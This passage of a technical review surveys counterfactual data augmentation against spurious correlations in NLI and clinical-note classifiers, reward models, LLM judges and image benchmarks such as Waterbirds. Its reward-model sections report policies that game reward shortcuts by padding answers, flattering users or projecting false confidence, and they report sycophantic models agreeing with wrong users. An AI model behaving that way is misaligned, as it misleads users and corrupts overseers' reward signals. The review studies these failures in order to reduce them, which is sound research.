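| Human edits | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieved words | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

Even without retrieval, GPT-3's edits were as useful as human ones on text from other sources. Retrieval added more than two points on SST-2 and tweets but nothing on Yelp. Human edits did better only on the edited IMDb reviews, which came from the same pool of workers. The comparison with ordinary augmentation is less informative, because ordinary augmentation did worse than no augmentation on all three other sources. The GPT-3 method with retrieval still depends on human work, since its sentiment retriever is trained on human edits.

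### Editing compared with reweighting

An attribute edit can also change the writer's style. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier that diagnoses conditions from clinical notes may learn the caregivers' writing habits, which are useless in another hospital. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) generate versions of each note in the styles of other caregivers and keep the diagnosis the same. If every note had a version in every caregiver's style, style would no longer predict the diagnosis.

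A careless rewrite can also change the medical content. For example, if a caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model that imitates this caregiver may insert a false reading into another patient's note. Feder and colleagues guard against this by matching patients on auxiliary data, such as medications and lab results. In one version of their method, they give a language model notes that the target caregiver wrote about similar patients, and the model rewrites the original note in that caregiver's style.

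The main clinical experiments use another version, which edits numerical representations of the notes instead of their wording. It borrows a technique called difference-in-differences from economics. To estimate what caregiver c would have written about patient i, it starts from an earlier note about that patient. It then adds the change observed in a similar patient j, who had the same first caregiver and whose later note c did write:

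x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre).

This assumes that a change of caregiver affects the notes of similar patients in the same way.

Reweighting could also remove the link between caregiver and diagnosis, without any assumptions about style. Each note would get the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y,c), where y is the diagnosis and c the caregiver. This leads to the same classifier as perfect edits when data is unlimited, but it is less reliable when data is limited, because the few notes that go against the link get very large weights.

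For example, suppose two diagnoses are equally common, two caregivers are equally busy, and each caregiver sees a different one of the diagnoses 95% of the time. Reweighting gives a note with the caregiver's usual diagnosis a weight of 0.53 and a note with the other diagnosis a weight of 10. The average squared weight is 5.26, so 1,000 reweighted notes carry about as much information as 190 unweighted ones. Accurate edits avoid this loss because every note counts equally. Feder and colleagues express the loss as a factor in an upper bound on the error. Their formula swaps the two distributions and would give a factor of only 1.81 here. The correct factor is 5.26, which strengthens their case for edits over reweighting.

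The bound for edited data has its own term, which measures how much the edited notes differ from real notes by the target caregiver. More data does not shrink this term. Editing therefore has the advantage when notes are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong, while reweighting should eventually do better if the edits are flawed and data is plentiful. In a simulation with eight values of the spurious feature, editing beat the other methods under a strong correlation even when the edits moved that feature only about a fifth of the way to its target. This fits the earlier result for linear models, in which incomplete attribute edits help in proportion to how much of the attribute they change.

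Feder and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT on real notes from MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital records, and tested it on notes from elsewhere. Their edits raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 in predicting conditions. Reweighting, GroupDRO and two penalty methods also helped, but less. The edits did not improve results on notes from the original source, as expected if style is a reliable clue there. The pattern was the same in a second task, dividing notes into sections.

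### Finding the shortcuts

Feder and colleagues knew in advance which feature they wanted to neutralise. Usually nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts, and three projects from 2025 and 2026 try to find them automatically.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looks for pairs of neighbouring words that predict a label in SNLI. The score for a word pair w and a label l is

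ln(count(w, l)) × ln(P(l | w) / P(l)).

"Nobody is" has the highest score, occurring 1,784 times in SNLI hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction". An older version of the score uses the count instead of its logarithm and ranks "in the" first, although that phrase is extremely common and hardly predicts the label.

For hypotheses containing the 20 highest-scoring word pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one case, it changed the premise so that two boys on a trampoline were indoors, which made "The boys are outside" false instead of true. Since the hypothesis stays the same, each biased word pair now appears with two different labels. Leaving the hypothesis unchanged also avoids a problem with the human edits, which added more negations to contradictory hypotheses.

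Román Jaimes then continued training ELECTRA-Small, a relative of BERT that had already been trained on all of SNLI. One version trained only on the 14,631 selected pairs and their rewrites. The other also trained on an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, newly drawn for each pass through the data. The contrast set consists of 468 pairs from SNLI's validation data and their rewrites.

| Further training | SNLI | Contrast set | Consistency (both versions right) |
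|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Selected pairs and rewrites | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the damage to ordinary accuracy. Román Jaimes attributes that damage to forgetting, but the distribution of labels may also have contributed. The rewrites are never neutral, so only a sixth of the edited set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. Adding ordinary pairs raises the neutral share to a quarter.

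The same procedure produced the contrast set and the training edits, so the model may have done well partly because it had learned how GPT-5-mini edits. The experiments include no data from other sources. Results on such data would be the most useful addition, because training on human edits of SNLI raised scores on similar edits but did not improve scores on MNLI.

Jin and colleagues use disagreement between models to find spurious words. They train five classifiers and list the five words in each text that most influence each classifier's prediction. They treat words on most of the lists as core features and words on only a few as spurious. In a review of a Nancy Drew film, for example, BERT relied heavily on "Nancy", whereas two other models relied on "enjoyed". However, this method would wrongly count a shortcut shared by most of the classifiers as a core feature. The five probably share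 quite a few shortcuts, because they have similar designs and were trained on the same data.

GPT-4o-mini then breaks the text into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". It changes the statements that contain core words to flip the label and keeps those that contain spurious words. The program swaps gendered words, shuffles some of the other statements and drops a few, and GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the result. One edited review called a film "great" but still complained that its timeline was "screwed up". Unlike a minimal edit, this method can change the wording and order of the whole text, which addresses the lack of variety that limits human edits.

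The third approach can find patterns that word counts would miss. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave GPT-4o batches of unlabelled MNLI pairs and asked it to suggest surface patterns, each with a line of Python code to detect it. One pattern was that the two sentences share more than two words, and another was that the hypothesis is at least 1.5 times as long as the premise. From the 625 suggestions, Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates, faulty code and patterns whose link to a label did not recur in held-out data, then kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. The search does not seem to depend much on GPT-4o, since an open-weight model proposed nine of the ten for about $3.

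### Using edits to test a model

A classifier may not rely on a pattern even if the pattern predicts the label in the data. To test whether it does, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove each pattern from a sample of sentence pairs without changing their labels. They used the Python code to confirm that the pattern was gone and had another language model judge the label without being shown the intended one. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should assign a lower probability to the label associated with that pattern after the edit.

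By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability BERT gave to entailment by 15 points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability it gave to contradiction by about 8. The pattern most strongly linked to a label, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, did not pass the test for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance, which is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, but it was not statistically significant with only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation.

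The test also cannot show that a feature is spurious. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". These are good evidence of toxicity, so a classifier should use them. On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect, although all were lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent". BERT may still use such words. To keep a review negative after removing "terrible", the editor has to leave or add some other criticism, which a good classifier will also recognise.

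Ravuru and Srivastava use the Python code to sort the original examples into groups rather than training on the edits, citing Joshi and He's finding that the effect depends on the type of edit. Several existing methods can then use the groups to rebalance the training. The best of them on HANS combines reweighting with a small auxiliary model that is given only the shortcuts, so that the main model is less likely to learn them. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT still failed on most of the pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label, with accuracies between 19% and 55% on the three types.

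On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on the ten most predictive single words gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical checks, so the more complex patterns helped. But with the auxiliary-model method, the single words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0% for the complex patterns. For known shortcuts, finding groups automatically and reweighting them is therefore a serious alternative to training on edits.

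### Label errors and traces of the editor

Few of these projects measured how accurate their edits were. Ravuru and Srivastava had one person check 100 accepted edits, of which 94 kept the label and 98 had lost the pattern. Five of the six label errors were in the 50 inference pairs. They were borderline cases, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely" and moved the pair towards neutral.

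An error rate of 10% is large compared with the effects being measured. If one edit in ten changes a contradiction to neutral and the classifier detects the change, its average probability for contradiction falls by up to ten points, even if it doesn't use the shortcut at all. The reported drops for patterns tied to entailment and contradiction are between about 7 and 15 points, so label errors could explain some of them, though probably not all. A change to neutral cannot explain the 11-point drop for long hypotheses, because those pairs were already neutral. RoBERTa's predictions also barely changed after the edits for three of the patterns, which suggests that those edits mostly preserved the labels.

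Román Jaimes kept a rewrite only if two language models approved it. One of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites. The paper gives no error rate from its manual checks. The two models had to assume that anything the premise leaves out is absent from the scene. Under this rule, a premise about a man on a bicycle contradicts "The man has a dog", though most people would call the pair neutral. Some of the new labels may follow this rule more closely than ordinary usage.

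Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of their edits. Their published example from SNLI starts with the woman on the cellphone and the neutral hypothesis "She talks to her boyfriend about plans that night". The edited hypothesis is "A man talks to his boyfriend while he is in a new car". The new label, contradiction, is right, but the edit changed the person's gender, dropped the plans and added a car. Such an example may still be useful for training, but it does not isolate one factor.

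Edits can also have a recognisable style, as the human edits of film reviews did. Neither Román Jaimes nor Jin and colleagues report a test for this. Such a style would matter most for the rewritten SNLI premises, because a model that recognised GPT-5-mini's style could rule out "neutral" without considering the hypothesis.

### Edits compared with ordinary generated text

Feder and colleagues compared their edits with other text from a language model. They selected short restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating at 0.72. The language model then rewrote each review to mention food or leave it out, guided by similar reviews that differed in this respect. As controls, the model wrote new reviews without such guidance and rewrote reviews in the style of a similar review.

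| Training data | No added link | Added link |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85% | 64% |
| Original reviews, reweighted | 84% | 68% |
| With new generated reviews | 80% | 62% |
| With rewrites in the style of a similar review | 84% | 70% |
| With rewrites that change the mention of food | 84% | 75% |

Generated text alone made the classifier worse, and targeted edits did five points better than untargeted rewrites. This is good evidence that the choice of edit matters, although it comes from a small dataset with an artificial correlation and a simple classifier. On clinical notes, unguided generation helped a little at other hospitals, but less than every method designed for such shifts.

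The evidence for Jin and colleagues' method is less clear. They compared it with AugGPT, which uses a language model to paraphrase the training texts without changing their labels, and with AutoCAD, an earlier method for generating edits that flip a text's label. The table shows BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data.

| Added to the training data | SST-2 | IMDb | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
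| Nothing | 92.8% | 91.5% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrases (AugGPT) | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.3% | 88.7% |
| AutoCAD edits | 94.9% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Jin and colleagues' edits | 94.9% | 95.4% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Paraphrases account for much of the improvement on three of the four datasets. On IMDb, a different control accounts for most of it instead. When GPT-4o-mini broke the reviews into statements and put them back together unchanged, BERT scored 94.9%, a gain of 3.4 points compared with 3.9 for the full method. Shuffling the statements without swapping gendered words gave 95.7%, more than the full method. Jin and colleagues do not state whether the sets of generated examples were equal in size. Their MNLI result also needs replication, because BERT scored well above the roughly 87% that RoBERTa, a stronger model, reached in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments.

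Jin and colleagues also used Kaushik and colleagues' human edits to test whether the gains came from removing shortcuts. BERT's accuracy on the film reviews rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. The starting figure is suspiciously low, since BERT had reached 88.3% in Kaushik and colleagues' own experiments without any edited training data. The test also left out paraphrases, the only comparison that could separate the effect of the edits from that of more text. Jin and colleagues did include paraphrases when they tested IMDb-trained models on other sources. There the edits beat paraphrases by 0.2 points on SST-2 and 2.4 on Yelp, on a measure of how well the model's scores separate two classes.

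Román Jaimes did not test ordinary generated examples for comparison. More SNLI pairs would probably not have raised consistency by 17.5 points, because ELECTRA had already trained on about 550,000 of them. But training on premises that GPT-5-mini had reworded without changing the label might have produced some of the gain, since GPT-5-mini wrote half of the contrast set.

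## Experiments on reward models

Counterfactual edits can also change a language model's behavior through the reward model that scores its answers during training. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The language model trained with these scores is called the policy.

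Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training raises this probability for the chosen answers.

### How length and flattery become shortcuts

In the 700,000 preference pairs used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from another widely used collection. When only one answer used lists or similar formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

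Reward models favor some traits more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. On average, these traits correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Commercial language models used as judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

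A policy then exploits the shortcut because it is trained to get high scores. The usual objective is the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If padding adds 0.2 to the score and β is 0.1, the odds of the padded answer over the unpadded one are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

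### What one added pair changes

Suppose the training data consist of the first three pairs below, in which the longer answer always wins.

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct, 80 words | wrong, 30 words |
| 2 | correct, 120 words | wrong, 70 words |
| 3 | correct, 90 words | wrong, 40 words |
| Added | correct, 80 words | wrong, 130 words |

Let the score be r = ac + bℓ, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the length in units of 50 words. In the first three pairs, the chosen answer scores a + b higher than the rejected one. The loss depends only on this sum, so a model that rewards only length fits as well as one that rewards only correctness. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally, so a = b, and a wrong answer then scores higher than a correct one if it is more than 50 words longer.

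The added pair is an attribute edit that pads the wrong answer from pair 1 without improving it. In this pair the correct answer leads by a − b, so training has to raise a above b. With more training, a keeps growing while b settles at ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. When a reaches 5, a wrong answer needs about 450 extra words to outscore a correct one. Some preference for length remains because the correct answer is longer in three pairs and shorter in only one. Padding the wrong answer in all three pairs would bring b to zero.

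If we insert an error into a correct answer without changing its length, the original's reward is higher by a, the weight on correctness. Training on this pair raises a and leaves b, the weight on length, unchanged. If we instead pair two correct answers of different lengths and label them a tie, the loss on that pair is lowest at b = 0.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) needs no list of spurious features, whereas padding helps only if someone has identified length as the problem. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues pick two other examples at random, which supply four off-topic answers. They label each of the prompt's own two answers as better than all four, which makes eight pairs, and label any two off-topic answers as tied, which makes six more. Every answer therefore wins four comparisons at its own prompt and loses four elsewhere. Its length and formatting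 are the same in both places, so they don't predict the winner in the added pairs.

A reward model could learn to prefer on-topic answers and still judge by length when both answers are on topic, as they usually are in practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Most of the added pairs were too easy, so they took a random half of them and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. On difficult chat questions it rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but on reasoning it fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only 1.2 points.

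They then trained policies on pairs of answers ranked by each reward model. The table gives the policies' win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a statistical adjustment for length, and their scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. ODIN is a reward model that learns separate scores for length and quality and uses only the quality score.

| Reward model | Win rate | Adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Characters per answer |
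|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

RRM shortened the answers although its training pairs were built without reference to length, so the reward model did not fully use the loophole. But ODIN, which controls only length, gained 15 points on the adjusted win rate, compared with 19 for RRM. The ties contributed almost nothing. RRM also had more than three times as many training pairs as the ordinary reward model, and the experiment does not control for this, although the added pairs contain no new text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the method is effective.

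The method can damage preferences that should hold for every prompt. In four of the eight pairs with a winner, the winner is an answer that people had rejected, possibly because it was unsafe. A tie can also rank a safe answer and an unsafe one as equal. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model.

### Editing the quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, which starts from the core features instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also uses neutral pairs, which are meant to differ only in spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues make these by pairing two existing answers with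 an unrelated question and labeling them a tie, since neither answer is useful for that question.

The experiments started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Roughly ten edited pairs and one neutral pair were generated for each original, and only those that an ordinary reward model classified incorrectly or with low confidence were kept. The final set was about 3.5 times the size of the original, which is close to the size of RRM's. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that compare two answers directly.

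| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

The Gemma-2-9B versions scored 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7% on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of RewardBench examples but largely preserves their meaning. Crome scored slightly below the ordinary model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.0% against 74.6%), as expected if it no longer uses a shortcut that still works on those pairs.

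Incomplete edits should do less harm here than in Joshi and He's linear classifier, where a core feature that the edits missed lost its weight. If the score is a weighted sum, any feature that is the same in both answers cancels out of the comparison, so training on the pair does not change that feature's weight. This is also true of spurious features, so quality edits alone cannot remove a preference for length. Consistent with this, every version of Crome with neutral pairs did better than the version without them.

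Crome's advantage over RRM on Gemma-2-9B came mostly from safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). The reward model may have done better only because it learned more about quality from Gemini. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B-IT, and concluded that Crome's strength may come from its causal method. But the lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so the editor's ability seems to matter a great deal. A control with ordinary preference pairs written by Gemini would help separate the two explanations.

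Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, rather than by training policies with it. At N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%. On prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, however, the attacks succeeded more often as N increased, whichever reward model was used. Between N = 2 and N = 32, their success rate rose less with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with the ordinary reward model (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

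### Teaching models not to defer to the user

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied a similar idea to the language model itself in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Sycophancy means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The user, a fictitious professor, agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true, so the user's opinion did not predict the right answer.

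Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, and tested them on 2,500 absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, all the models tended to accept a false sum if the user accepted it. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, but the smallest accepted every one. Wei and colleagues suspect that the smallest model could not distinguish true training claims from false ones. They had removed the claims that each model misclassified, and without this filter a 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically.

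Both the training and test prompts featured a professor who stated an opinion on a claim, so the results show transfer to new subjects more clearly than transfer to new ways of expressing an opinion. Reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a user's wrong suggestion caused the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B to stop preferring the correct answer in 51% of cases on a mathematics test.

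### Judges, probes and equal rewards

Language models that judge answers have similar weaknesses. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), adding biasing cues overturned 22% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts and 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these changes may be noise, because the cues also corrected 291 of Claude's wrong verdicts while making 384 correct ones wrong. The paper proposes training judges on controlled variations of such cues.

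*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses label-flipping edits to train judges that decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites each training answer to reverse the verdict, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, must confirm the reversal whichever of the two answers comes first. Qwen3-8B then learns both to judge single answers and to pick the right one from each pair. Its average score over six criteria rose from 87.9 to 90.4, on a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight. The test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, so the gain may not come from relying less on spurious features.

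Edits can also help decide how much weight each training pair gets. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to strip formatting, verbosity and similar features from the chosen answer, and measures how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes. Pairs with large changes get less weight in training, and the edited answers never become training examples. On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, another test of reward models, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-4B reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still only chance level. The weights need constant updating, since accuracy fell to 38.5% when the researchers computed them only once, before training.

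*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) works on the policy's rewards instead. It uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, each labelled for whether that information should affect the answer. A patient's age, for example, may matter to a medical question. Where the information should not affect the answer, the method equalises the expected rewards within the pair.

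### Who decides what counts as quality

In Crome, a language model, Gemini, both chooses the core attributes and makes the edits. If Gemini associates technical language with accuracy, its "improved" answers will contain more jargon, and the reward model will learn to prefer jargon. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature such as length can change along with clarity. They rely on the neutral pairs to correct for this, but those pairs use unrelated questions and so leave the same loophole as RRM. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such preferences in language-model judges, so the risk is not just theoretical.

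Edits that remove a trait may also be less faithful than edits that add one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added a trait and 8.0 when they removed one. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly control for the editor's style by rewriting each answer twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it, and comparing the two rewrites.

They also fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated trait is the rejected one. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall RewardBench performance held up. The aim was for the models to prefer each trait as often as people do, rather than to be indifferent to it. People often have good reasons to prefer a list, so a reward model that always penalised lists would also be wrong.

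### Compared with penalising length

A developer worried only about length can subtract a length penalty from the reward model's score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CoLD* on reward models that score individual steps in mathematical solutions. When the reward model picked the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B, the penalty reduced the average length from 440 to 398 tokens and barely changed accuracy (57.9% to 58.2%). A learned correction for length reduced the average to 258 tokens and raised accuracy to 61.5%. A fixed penalty can even make a length bias worse. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models already gave longer mathematical answers lower scores, which a penalty would reduce further.

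In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a worse side effect when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with a length penalty. Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The policy had apparently replaced one shortcut, writing longer answers, with another, expressing more confidence.

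This risk also applies to augmentation that targets a single feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench accuracy, can always distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward model and tracking at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the policy's answers. Liu and colleagues tracked answer length for the policies they trained with RRM, but not confidence or sycophancy.

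## Benchmark tests of image mixing with known groups

Theory gives little reason to expect random blending to help the groups where models fail. Random blending leaves the link between bird and background mostly intact and, by the minimum-variance theorem, can favour a constant background. Selective mixing is meant to avoid both problems, and researchers have tested it on benchmarks such as Waterbirds, where they know the group of every image.

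### How LISA chooses its pairs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced the best-known version, LISA. They call the spurious feature, such as the background on Waterbirds, the domain. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples at random, and draw a blending weight λ from a Beta distribution.
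2. With probability p, give each example a random partner that has the same label but comes from a different domain. Otherwise, give each example a partner from the same domain with a different label.
3. Average each example with its partner, using the weights λ and 1 − λ, average their labels in the same way, and train on the blends.

A same-label blend might combine a gull at sea with a gull in a forest. A same-background blend might combine a gull and a woodpecker, both in forests. The second blend's label depends on λ, which the network cannot infer from the background because both scenes are forests.

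Yao and colleagues set p to 0.5 on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities in which the network has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. On CivilComments, where the domains are eight demographic identities mentioned in the comments, they used only same-label pairs. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
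|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Blending random pairs | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Blending within each group | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting and random pairs | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Reweighting and blending within groups | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

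Mixing random pairs of images lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. A combination of MixUp, CutMix and colour changes also lowered it in 2026 experiments. LISA raised worst-group accuracy over standard training by 25.5 points on Waterbirds and 41.5 on CelebA, but reweighting alone raised it by 24.3 and 35.5 points, and GroupDRO did slightly better than LISA on Waterbirds. LISA also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 91.8%, about as much as GroupDRO did.

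Yao and colleagues conclude that LISA works by cancelling the spurious correlation, because the other ways of blending helped less. They also measured how much a network's outputs differ between backgrounds for birds with the same label, a measure close to the within-label condition that Veitch and colleagues derived. On Waterbirds this divergence was 1.89 after standard training, 2.91 after blending random pairs and 0.13 after LISA. LISA had clearly made the network less sensitive to the background, but they did not include reweighting or GroupDRO in the comparison, and these might have had the same effect.

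The paper's main theorem concerns least-squares classifiers on Gaussian data with two labels and two domains, where the difference between the class centres is the same in both domains. In this setting, LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or random MixUp if the spurious correlation is strong enough, if even the rare groups have many more examples than there are features, and if some further conditions hold. The theorem does not cover reweighting.

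LISA also did better than standard training on five datasets with new test domains. The largest gain was on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, where accuracy rose from 70.3% to 77.1%, although results there varied by about six points between runs. The other gains were between 0.9 and 3.2 points. On three of the five datasets, LISA blended any two examples with the same label, regardless of domain, because that worked best. Yao and colleagues found that blending random pairs did better than LISA on datasets without a spurious correlation.

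### Choosing pairs already rebalances the data

The choice of pairs changes how often each group appears in training. To control for this, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, trained networks on the selected pairs without blending them, a test Yao and colleagues did not run.

The effect is large on Waterbirds. Suppose every image gets a partner with the same background and a different label. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the training set, and each needs a waterbird on land as its partner. There are only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so each one serves as a partner about 62 times in a single pass through the data. Waterbirds on land are then 1.2% of the first images in the pairs and 73% of the partners, or 37% of all images used.

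The same calculation for the other groups gives these shares:

| Group | Training set | Same background, different label | Same label, different background | LISA (half of each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 37.1% | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 12.9% | 38.4% | 25.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 37.1% | 11.6% | 24.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

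Same-background pairs balance the labels within each background, so waterbirds make up half of the birds on land and half of those on water. Same-label pairs balance the backgrounds within each label, so half of each kind of bird is on land. In both cases, the background no longer predicts the label, even without blending any images.

This happens with any two labels and two backgrounds, however skewed the data, as long as no group is empty. Let π(y, a) be the share of images with label y and background a, and let y′ be the other label. With same-background pairs, the new share of the group is

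½[π(y, a) + π(y′, a)] = ½π(a),

where π(a) is the share of all images with background a. The result is the same for both labels. For same-label pairs, the new share is likewise half the share of the label, whatever the background.

LISA alternates between the two kinds of pair, which nearly removes the link between bird type and background. After mixing, waterbirds make up 39% of the birds on land and 32% of those on water, compared with 1.6% and 85% in the training set.

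Other ways of choosing pairs do not have this effect. If the only requirement is that partners have different labels, landbirds and waterbirds appear equally often, but about 95% of each are still on their usual background.

### What blending adds

To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues put both images of each pair into the training batch unblended, then randomly dropped half of the batch to keep its size the same. Any difference from standard training must then come from resampling. They compared this on five datasets with blending the same pairs, and ran each method nine times.

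| Dataset | Improvement from resampling alone | Effect of blending |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All of it | None for the best pairs |
| CivilComments | All of it | Negative for the best pairs |
| School yearbook portraits | Part | Further gain from same-label pairs |
| Titles of scientific preprints | Part | Further gain for all kinds of pair |
| Hospital readmissions | Part | Small further gain |

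On Waterbirds, the best pairs had the same background but different labels. They worked equally well blended or unblended, but no better than sampling images from the four groups equally often. On CivilComments, none of the many combinations that Teney and colleagues tried beat equal sampling either.

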